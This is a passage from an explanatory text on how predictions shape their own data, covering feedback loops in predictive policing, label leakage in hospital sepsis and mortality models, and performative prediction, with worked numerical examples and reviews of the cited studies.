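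Weighting discovered and reported incidents equally reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The formula gives the top area about 60% of the patrols against the runner-up and 66% against the random area, three to five points too many. This error is modest, but the simulation assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues suspect this assumption made the result look better.

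### A repair and what it assumes

The remedy is to discard some of the discovered incidents from the data. If the software sends police to an area 90% of the time, the force discards each incident they discover there with 90% probability.

Suppose areas A and B have the same crime rate, and an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either. Over 1,000 days, the officer visits A 900 times and B 100 times, discovering 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's incidents and 10% of B's leaves 9 in each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. This method is related to inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to records that were less likely to be collected.

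In the urn simulations, this filter brought the patrols to the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to PredPol's own algorithm, running each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the true rates. With it, they stayed near the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The software needs no changes, because the police force only filters the data going in.

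The filter works only if officers discover crime at the same rate relative to its true level in both areas. Suppose the officer stops and searches twice as many people in A and so discovers crime on 20% of visits. The records now contain 180 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the filter leaves 18 and 9. A appears to have twice as much crime as B, although their true levels are equal. This happens because the filter corrects only for where the software sent the police, not for how they behaved there. The filter also needs some patrols in both areas, since a force that never goes to A has no discovered incidents there to keep.

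Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime, and that the repair may not work without their assumption. To check the assumption, a police force would need data from outside its own records, like the Oakland survey.

### The objection that the software uses reported crime

Defenders of predictive policing say the feedback loop matters little. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, argue that most place-based systems train on crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery, and not on arrests. They say any loop would lead police towards places where residents are calling for help. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but the urn model partly supports their argument, since the error disappears when all the weight is on reported incidents and the reports are accurate.

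The reports are not accurate, however. Isaac cites a study of the US national crime survey from 1973 to 2005, in which victims said they had told the police about only 40% of non-lethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Low reporting distorts a ranking of neighbourhoods only if the reporting rate varies between them.

Suppose one district has 100 robberies and its residents report 20% of them, while another has 60 and its residents report 50%. The police records show 20 robberies in the first district and 30 in the second, so the software sends patrols to the safer district from the first day, before any patrol has affected the data.

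*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulates the effect of uneven crime reporting using data from Bogotá, where a regular survey asks residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it. Akpinar and colleagues found that predicted hotspots can move from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with high or medium crime and high reporting, so that some places get too many patrols and others too few. They note that earlier research on feedback loops is of little help here, because it dealt with crime discovered by police rather than crime reported by victims.

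The Bogotá survey estimates how many crimes in each of the city's districts never reach the police, which police records alone can't show. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) builds on the same kind of simulation to develop a way of fitting aftershock models when some crimes are missing. Its simulated police records keep each crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate in the survey, so the share of missing crimes varies by district.

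Other recent work shows how hard it is to manage without such a survey. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses data from Baltimore, assumes that the police database contains every crime that happened, and acknowledges that this is untrue. It also applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which leaves out the differences in reporting that caused the problem in Bogotá.

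*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a check that uses the official records themselves. It compares each area's pattern of reported crime with those in similar areas and flags the areas that stand out. The paper states that this cannot estimate how much crime is missing from the records. If residents of all the similar areas distrust the police equally, none of those areas will stand out.

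Residents' reports also depend on the police to some extent. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head went with only a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Police violence in Milwaukee had a larger effect. After officers beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have. A forecast based on those calls would have shown the neighbourhoods becoming safer.

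One practical response is to forecast only crimes that people are likely to report whether or not the police are around. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh that, for this reason, chose hotspots using predictions of homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. This choice weakens the feedback from patrols, but victims of rape and assault may still be less willing to go to the police in some neighbourhoods than in others.

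### What the field trials measured

Between 2011 and 2013, the Los Angeles Police Department tested PredPol's method in three divisions. Every day the software and a police analyst each produced a map of 20 boxes per shift, and officers received one of the two at random. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map.

Mohler and colleagues recognized that patrols would distort any measure of accuracy, because an officer in a box may deter the crime that the software had forecast. They therefore ran "silent tests" in one Los Angeles police division and two in Kent, England, scoring only the sets of boxes that officers had not received. The table gives the share of the targeted crimes that happened inside the boxes.

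| Division | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

These figures are a kind of sensitivity, and on them the software was clearly better than the analysts, but its precision was very low. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell inside the software's boxes over 117 days. At 40 boxes a day, that is roughly one crime per hundred boxes. A low figure is expected when each box covers about a city block for twelve hours, but it means that a "predicted crime location" on a map will probably have no recorded crime of the kind forecast.

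When Southwest's officers did receive the software's maps, the share of crime inside the boxes fell from 4.7% to 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues had expected a fall because patrols prevent some crime, which would mean the software scored worse because it was useful. But the difference is a handful of crimes and could easily be chance.

A silent test stops the day's patrols from changing the day's labels, but the labels are still reported crimes. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that victims under-report every type of crime in the trial and that this affects both the software and the analysts. Comparing the two is fair only if people report crime at about the same rate in the places each one chose. If the software tended to pick areas where residents are more likely to report crime, it would look more accurate than it was.

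The trials also tested whether the maps reduced crime. With the software's maps and an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4%, or about four crimes per division per week. The reduction with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Brantingham and colleagues concede that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the software's maps worked better than the analysts'.

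### Arrests by race

Brantingham and colleagues re-examined the Los Angeles trials to see whether the software had led to biased arrests. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the software's maps and days with the analysts' maps. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the software's days. They attribute this to more crime in the software's boxes, since arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

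This is useful evidence that the software did not make arrests much more skewed than the analysts did. It doesn't establish much about whether either was fair, because both relied on police data. If the analysts were sending officers to over-policed neighbourhoods, the software could match them and still be unfair. Brantingham and colleagues say their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are systematically biased.

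The trials were also a weak test for a feedback loop. Each division used one of the two kinds of map each day, chosen at random, and the crimes recorded on all days went into the same database. If patrols on the software's days had distorted the records, the distortion would have affected both kinds of map. The trials lasted only five to eight months in each division, and the software trained on burglary and car crime, for which the loop should be weakest.

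Isaac reanalysed the arrests and reached a different conclusion. In Southwest, arrests of Black people inside the boxes were 122% higher on the software's days, and Isaac found the overall rise in Black arrest rates to be statistically significant, unlike the rises for white and Latino people. The significance test is unreliable because Isaac converted the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents and then ran a test designed for raw counts. In a division with few Black residents, this makes a small number of arrests look like a large number of observations. Dividing by population also can't change the percentage increase within a group, since the same people live there on both kinds of day.

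A stronger point in Isaac's thesis is that Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every kind of offence, although the software forecast burglary and car crime. In one division, over 41% of all arrests were for minor matters such as loitering or drug possession, and under 11% were for property crime. Officers have wide discretion over minor arrests, so a count that mixes them with burglary arrests is a poor measure of whether the forecasts were right.

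### When patrols add records and when they remove them

Jabri's study gives more direct evidence of what happens inside a box. It covers a US jurisdiction of over a million people, which Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019 the police there added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with boxes of similar risk that they did not receive after it.

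Serious property and violent crime fell by nearly 30%, or about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes from an average of about 9. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. The average of 9 in 1,000 is close to the one in a hundred from Los Angeles several years earlier.

Other records went up, including calls about gunfire, which increased by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, roughly equal to their usual rate. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that officers hear the shots and call them in. Either explanation weakens the argument that reported crime is safe to train on, because gunfire calls were among the inputs to the forecasts. There was weaker evidence of an increase in traffic incidents, which the police usually record only when an officer makes a stop.

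The effects also differed by race. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell in the boxes, while arrests of Black people did not fall proportionately. Arrests in traffic incidents shifted towards Black people. Some of these estimates are only marginally significant, and Jabri had data on where the software sent patrol cars but not on where they went.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Patrols that deter burglary leave fewer burglaries in the records, so the software gradually sends fewer patrols to the area, even if crime would return once they left. Patrols that produce traffic stops or gunfire calls add to the records, and a system trained on those records will send more patrols to the same place.

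## Labels that leak into the prediction: hospital risk models

In hospitals, the label, or the doctor's suspicion behind it, often influences the model's forecast. The model can then look accurate because it repeats what the staff have already concluded. This is the reverse of predictive policing, where the software's forecasts affect the records later used to test them.

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as bringing in information about the target that "should not be legitimately available". The target is whatever the model has to predict. For a forecast, the definition rules out anything that nobody knew when the forecast was due. A leaky model does well on any test whose data contain the same information, then fails in use because the information doesn't exist yet. (Language models have a similar problem when test answers appear in their training data.)

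Leakage takes three main forms in medicine:

- A later record serves as an input. For example, a model that forecasts deaths in hospital receives diagnoses that staff entered after the patient died.
- A clinician's reaction serves as an input. A model that forecasts a dangerous infection receives the fact that a doctor has ordered antibiotics.
- The test's own result helps to define the disease. Diagnostic researchers call this *incorporation bias*, and the FDA's rule that a reference standard must ignore the new test's result is meant to prevent it.

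*Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes incorporation bias in public datasets for autism screening. People answer a short questionnaire, and a fixed rule turns their answers into the label. Many researchers then train models to predict that label from the same answers. Such a model only has to learn the scoring rule, so good performance is not evidence that it can recognise autism.

Later records clearly fit the definition of leakage. A clinician's reaction, such as an antibiotic order, is a less clear case because it is already in the file at the time of the forecast. It still counts as leakage because the forecast is meant to come before the clinician's reaction, just as it was meant to come before the teacher's letter home in the school example.

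Some leaks are harder to anticipate. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) gives the example of a dataset that combines mostly ill patients from one source with mostly healthy ones from another. If someone numbers the patients in order, a model can predict the illness from the patient number.

### Diagnosis codes finalised after discharge

Hospitals assign each stay diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, largely for billing. Staff can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after discharge.

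Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much information these diagnostic codes contain about patients' outcomes. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, with 180,640 patients admitted to one US medical centre between 2008 and 2019. They trained three common kinds of model to predict deaths during the hospital stay from the codes alone, without blood pressure, laboratory results or medication.

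They scored the models by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counted as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The three models scored between 0.971 and 0.976, better than published models that had many other kinds of information about the same patients. Some of the most important codes were cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. On the first day, a doctor trying to forecast a death would not have had these codes.

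A superficial injury to the cornea was also among the 20 most important codes for one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff who take the time to record a scratched eye are probably looking after a stable patient. If so, the code helped the model because it reflected what the staff were paying attention to.

They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, starting with the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, even though those codes are assigned after discharge, as documented for both databases.

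The review did not measure how much the codes raised each study's score. Staff would have known about some conditions, such as diabetes or a broken leg, when the patient arrived, so the effect probably varies. The 40% figure applies only to studies of these two databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that research on private hospital data is at least as bad, but acknowledge that they have no evidence.

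### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme reaction to an infection. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before sepsis sets in. Its early symptoms are vague, and doctors miss many cases.

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of Epic Systems' medical records software, which serves 54% of US patients according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version, released in 2018, gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics.

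The training labels for Epic's sepsis model came from what doctors did. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on almost 40,000 hospitalisations at Michigan, using a definition of sepsis closer to the government's, found 0.63.

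Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked how much of the model's accuracy came from before the doctors had acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each one they took the highest score the model had given up to a cut-off time, because a hospital's alarm goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They used three cut-offs:

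| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up when the body is short of oxygen. The sensitivity and precision are for alarms at a score of 6 or more, the hospital's threshold.

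For every row, Kamran and colleagues used the same scores, which the model had produced in normal operation, and changed only which ones counted. The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, when a forecast is no longer useful. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more revealing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria. When scores from after those orders were excluded, the model could not tell who would develop sepsis. Its precision was 5%, about what the hospital would have got by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis.

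The score also depended on which order was used as the cut-off. It fell only to 0.61 when the cut-off was the order for fluids, but to 0.53 when it was the order for a blood culture, a test that doctors may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, told the University of Michigan that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

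### Leaked suspicion or too little data

An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, so even a model with no leakage would do worse. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders each had on file when treatment began. In all five groups, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap was smaller for patients with more data, which suggests that a lack of data explains part of it.

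Kamran and colleagues also built a simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two cut-offs, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. If the simpler model's drop shows how much harder the earlier task is, then about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop came from its reliance on doctors' orders. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores may also reflect worry about the patient. Kamran and colleagues attribute the Epic model's drop to both the harder task and the reliance on orders.

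### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. The range fell to 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture were counted.

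The new model therefore loses very little performance when the doctors' reactions are removed, and it beat the old one on the same patients at all four sites. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one.

The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, an alarm threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases there. At the same threshold, precision was between 13% and 26%, so most alarms were false.

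In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis supplied the labels.

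Dutta and colleagues then applied Kamran's method and concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before treatment, but one of their results doesn't fit that conclusion. Under Sepsis-3, the definition the model was trained on, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, rose at the same time. The restriction may therefore have changed the mix of patients, in which case leakage would not explain the whole fall. The fall still needs an explanation, particularly since the second version's inputs include medication and procedures.

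### Labels made from doctors' orders

The labels still depend on doctors' reactions even after those reactions are removed from the inputs. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if their organs are getting worse around the time of a suspected infection. Databases don't record suspicion, so researchers infer it from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. So if nobody notices or treats a patient's sepsis, the dataset labels that patient as not having had it.

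Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise and treat 80 of them. A model flags everyone who receives antibiotics. The records contain 80 cases of sepsis, all flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 100%. The true sensitivity is 80%, and every flag came after a doctor had decided to treat. The 20 patients whom both the doctors and the model missed count as true negatives.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) covers 40,132 intensive care stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The data had no culture results, so the researchers counted at least three days of antibiotics as a suspected infection. By construction, all 4,134 sepsis patients had received them, compared with only 3% of the other patients. A model given only whether a patient had received three days of antibiotics would have an AUROC of 0.98 on these labels, without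 any information about the patient's body.

Alerts can also influence the labels. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the model was already in use at all four sites. They point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version was already sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have been inflated too. The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids this problem.

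The labels may also come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the official onset of sepsis. A model could therefore predict that onset three hours ahead and still be four hours later than the clinicians' average choice.

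### The same forecasts, scored differently

A sepsis model produces dozens of scores for each patient, and evaluators have to decide which ones to count. The Berlin study shows how much the results depend on this choice. Its researchers applied a model trained on MIMIC-IV to the Charité patients and scored the same predictions in several ways.

*Continuous* scoring compares every hourly prediction with whether sepsis began within the next six hours, and gave an AUROC of 0.67. *Fixed-horizon* scoring uses one prediction per patient, from six hours before sepsis began, and gave 0.61. *Peak* scoring uses the highest prediction of the stay, as Kamran and colleagues did, and gave an AUROC close to that of continuous scoring.

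Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset time, so the researchers also have to choose when to stop scoring them. If they choose discharge, many of these patients are about to go home and look healthy, which makes them easy to tell apart from sepsis patients. The researchers can instead give each one an artificial onset time borrowed from a sepsis patient. On the American data, this lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14. It raised the peak AUROC by 0.04 there and by 0.08 in Berlin, because patients without sepsis were scored for less time and had fewer chances to get a high score by luck.

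The AUROC of 0.47 from Michigan means that patients who developed sepsis tended to have slightly lower scores than the others, which is strange for a model that merely lacks information. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and those who received none of the four orders could be scored until they left. Their longer stays probably lowered the AUROC somewhat, but that would not easily explain why the Epic model's AUROC fell more than the simpler model's on the same patients.

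Evaluating a model on each patient's highest score can also inflate its measured performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, without training it on local patients. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62.

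| | Scored per patient | Scored per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-patient method uses the time sepsis began to choose which predictions count. In effect, this leaks the label into the scoring, even if the label doesn't leak into the model's inputs. If the model raises a false alarm on Monday for a patient who develops sepsis on Friday, that alarm isn't counted. Here the patients without sepsis also had short stays, with a median under five hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

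Neither figure is right for every purpose. The per-patient figure better reflects whether the model ever flags a patient who is about to develop sepsis, while the per-prediction figure better reflects what a nurse experiences when an alarm goes off. Hospitals often mute repeat alarms, and muting them for eight hours in the Boston data reduced the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms led to the muting of later alarms that would have been useful.

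### Is it fair to score only before treatment?

Someone defending the first Epic model could say that Kamran's test removes the clearest cases. Doctors act fastest when sepsis is obvious, so cutting off the data at their first order leaves the model with very little data on those patients. And if a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00 and the model raises an alarm at 10:05, the alarm is still correct about the patient.

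The model was right, and for some purposes that is enough. A hospital counting last year's sepsis cases from its records can use the doctors' orders freely, and 0.87 is then the more relevant figure. But hospitals use the Epic model as an early warning, and an alarm that comes after the doctor's order is too late for that purpose.

The second version scored between 0.80 and 0.90 under a similar cut-off, which suggests that the test is not impossibly hard. These scores are not directly comparable with Michigan's 0.47 because the data included many emergency visits, where the sick are easier to tell from the well. However, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the second version also did better in that comparison.

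The objection is stronger against the choice of orders. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, but doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons, and they give antibiotics before surgery. When these orders are made for other reasons, the cut-off comes before anyone suspected sepsis, excluding data the model could fairly have used. Still, the AUROC was only 0.53 when the blood culture alone set the cut-off, so a more specific sign of suspicion leads to much the same conclusion.

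Early antibiotics may also prevent sepsis and make a correct warning look like a false alarm, which no choice of cut-off can fix.

### Treatment records in blocks of time

Timing errors also affect programs that recommend treatment. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns which actions lead to the best results. Medical researchers train such programs on the records of past patients, including those with sepsis. Hospital staff take measurements and make decisions at irregular times, so researchers often divide the records into equal blocks of time, such as four hours.

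Summarizing patient records in blocks of time can obscure the order of events. Suppose a nurse gives a patient fluids at 1 pm and measures a higher blood pressure at 3 pm. If the block runs from noon to 4 pm, its summary includes both the decision to give fluids and the 3 pm reading. A program that treats this summary as what the staff knew before the decision is using an effect of the treatment as an input.

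*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to study a related fault. Real decisions come at uneven intervals, but a program trained on equal blocks of time learns to act on a fixed schedule and adapts poorly when the intervals vary. The usual check on past records can't detect this weakness if the researchers divided the test records into the same blocks. The paper warns that a falsely good result could be used to justify a trial on real patients, and it recommends keeping the original intervals.

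### Dating every input and every label

The practical defence is to list who created each input and label and when it entered the record, which may be much later than the time it describes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance, using only data the system had stored by then, and publishing a short statement on when each kind of variable becomes available.

Their example of a misleading date is the "present on admission" mark that US hospitals can add to a diagnosis. Staff add the mark after they have assigned the codes, so the diagnosis may not be available for a forecast on the first day, even though the mark makes it seem safe to use.

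For an invented patient and a forecast due at 10:00, the list might look like this:

| Item | Time it describes | Time it entered the record | Who created it | Use in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 9:40 | 9:41 | Bedside monitor | Yes |
| Blood test result | 9:30 | 11:10 | Laboratory | No, it arrived too late |
| Order for a blood culture | 9:50 | 9:50 | A doctor who suspects an infection | Only if the forecast is for someone other than that doctor |
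| Code for septic shock | 14:00 | Six days after discharge | Billing staff | No, it arrived too late |
| Sepsis label | 14:00 | Months later | A researcher's rule, applied to the doctor's orders | No, this is what the model has to predict |

Evaluators can identify the blood test and the billing code as leaks from their dates alone. They can't catch the culture order this way, because it was on file ten minutes before the forecast. For that they need the column of names, which shows that the doctor who ordered the culture also supplied part of the sepsis label. When one person's judgement affects both an input and the label, evaluators should rescore the model using only data from before that person acted.

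## Predictions that bring about the outcome they are scored on

An accurate record can still hide an error, as it did for the borrower whom a higher interest rate pushed into default. Suppose a model predicts that 100 intensive care patients will die. Their doctors believe it and withdraw treatment, and all 100 die, though 30 would have lived with treatment. The hospital correctly records all 100 deaths, so the model has no false positives and a precision of 100%.

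To find the 30 mistakes, the hospital would need each patient's *counterfactual outcome*, Y_hidden, which is what would have happened if the staff had never seen the model's output. Y_shown, the outcome when they do see it, is death for all 100 patients, but Y_hidden is death for only 70. The doctors wanted to know who would die under ordinary care, so Y_hidden is the ground truth for their purpose, and the model was wrong about 30% of the patients it flagged.

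By that standard, even a correct death certificate is not an independent label. Among patients who would have lived under ordinary care, the recorded deaths are exactly the patients the model flagged.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome, as it did for these 30 patients, and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about, as it did for the other 70. Both kinds prevent the hospital from learning what treatment would have done for any of the 100.

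### Warnings that prevent what they predict

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

Suppose the model flags 100 such patients. Without the warning, 60 of them would have had low blood pressure, but early treatment prevents it in 45 of those 60. The table compares this case with the withdrawal of treatment.

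| | Treatment withdrawn | Early treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Would have had the outcome without the output | 70 | 60 |
| Had the outcome | 100 | 15 |
| Precision in the records | 100% | 15% |
| Precision against the counterfactual outcome | 70% | 60% |

Judged by the records, the hospital would keep the first model and scrap the second, which spared 45 patients.

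Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model to newer data may not be the best response. In the example, the refitted model would predict a 15% risk for these patients. The warnings might then stop, and the patients might no longer be treated early.

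### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings, P(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the size of the model's error on a case Z. A model is *performatively stable* if

θ = arg min over θ′ of E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from P(θ).

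No other model would have fitted the resulting data better than the one that helped produce them, and retraining on those data gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same formula can describe the bank. Suppose 70% of its riskier borrowers would default if everyone paid the same interest rate. The bank charges more when it forecasts a higher default rate, and every 10 points of forecast above 50% add 2 points to the actual rate.

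1. The bank trains a model on its old loans and forecasts a default rate of 70%. It raises the interest rate, and 74% default.
2. It retrains the model, which now forecasts 74%. The bank raises the rate again, and 74.8% default.
3. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75%, and 75% default.

The final model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that among borrowers with a forecast of 75%, exactly 75% default. It also causes five extra defaults for every 100 riskier borrowers, and the bank's new records contain no evidence of the original 70%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that a stable model's optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

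Looking for the most accurate model doesn't solve this. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest average error on the data it produces itself. For the riskier borrowers, that model would forecast 83%, and about 77% would default. Its calibration is worse, but its average squared error is slightly lower, because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. The model gains accuracy by making more of these borrowers default. (In the full example, safer borrowers pay less and default less often.)

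Both concepts compare models only with one another. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) observe that the framework leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. To know whether deploying a model does harm, an overseer needs to compare it with deploying none.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

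Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of retraining. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patients. As long as the hospital follows the rule, nobody in this group can survive on ECMO and prove the forecast wrong. If the machines improve, the hospital won't learn that these patients could now benefit.

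### How a harmful model can improve its score

A harmful model can look good even if it is never retrained. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment.

Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

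With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result looks like this:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the gap between the two groups has widened.

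The proof covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the single feature the model uses each have two possible values. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. After deployment, it treats only one of the two groups defined by the feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group and goes to the group with the better forecast, the AUROC can't fall, however well or badly the model did on past data.

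Whether a change in AUROC is good news depends on what the hospital did before:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

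The last row includes the successful sepsis warning. High-risk patients get a treatment they didn't get before and do better, so they become harder to tell apart from everyone else and the AUROC falls.

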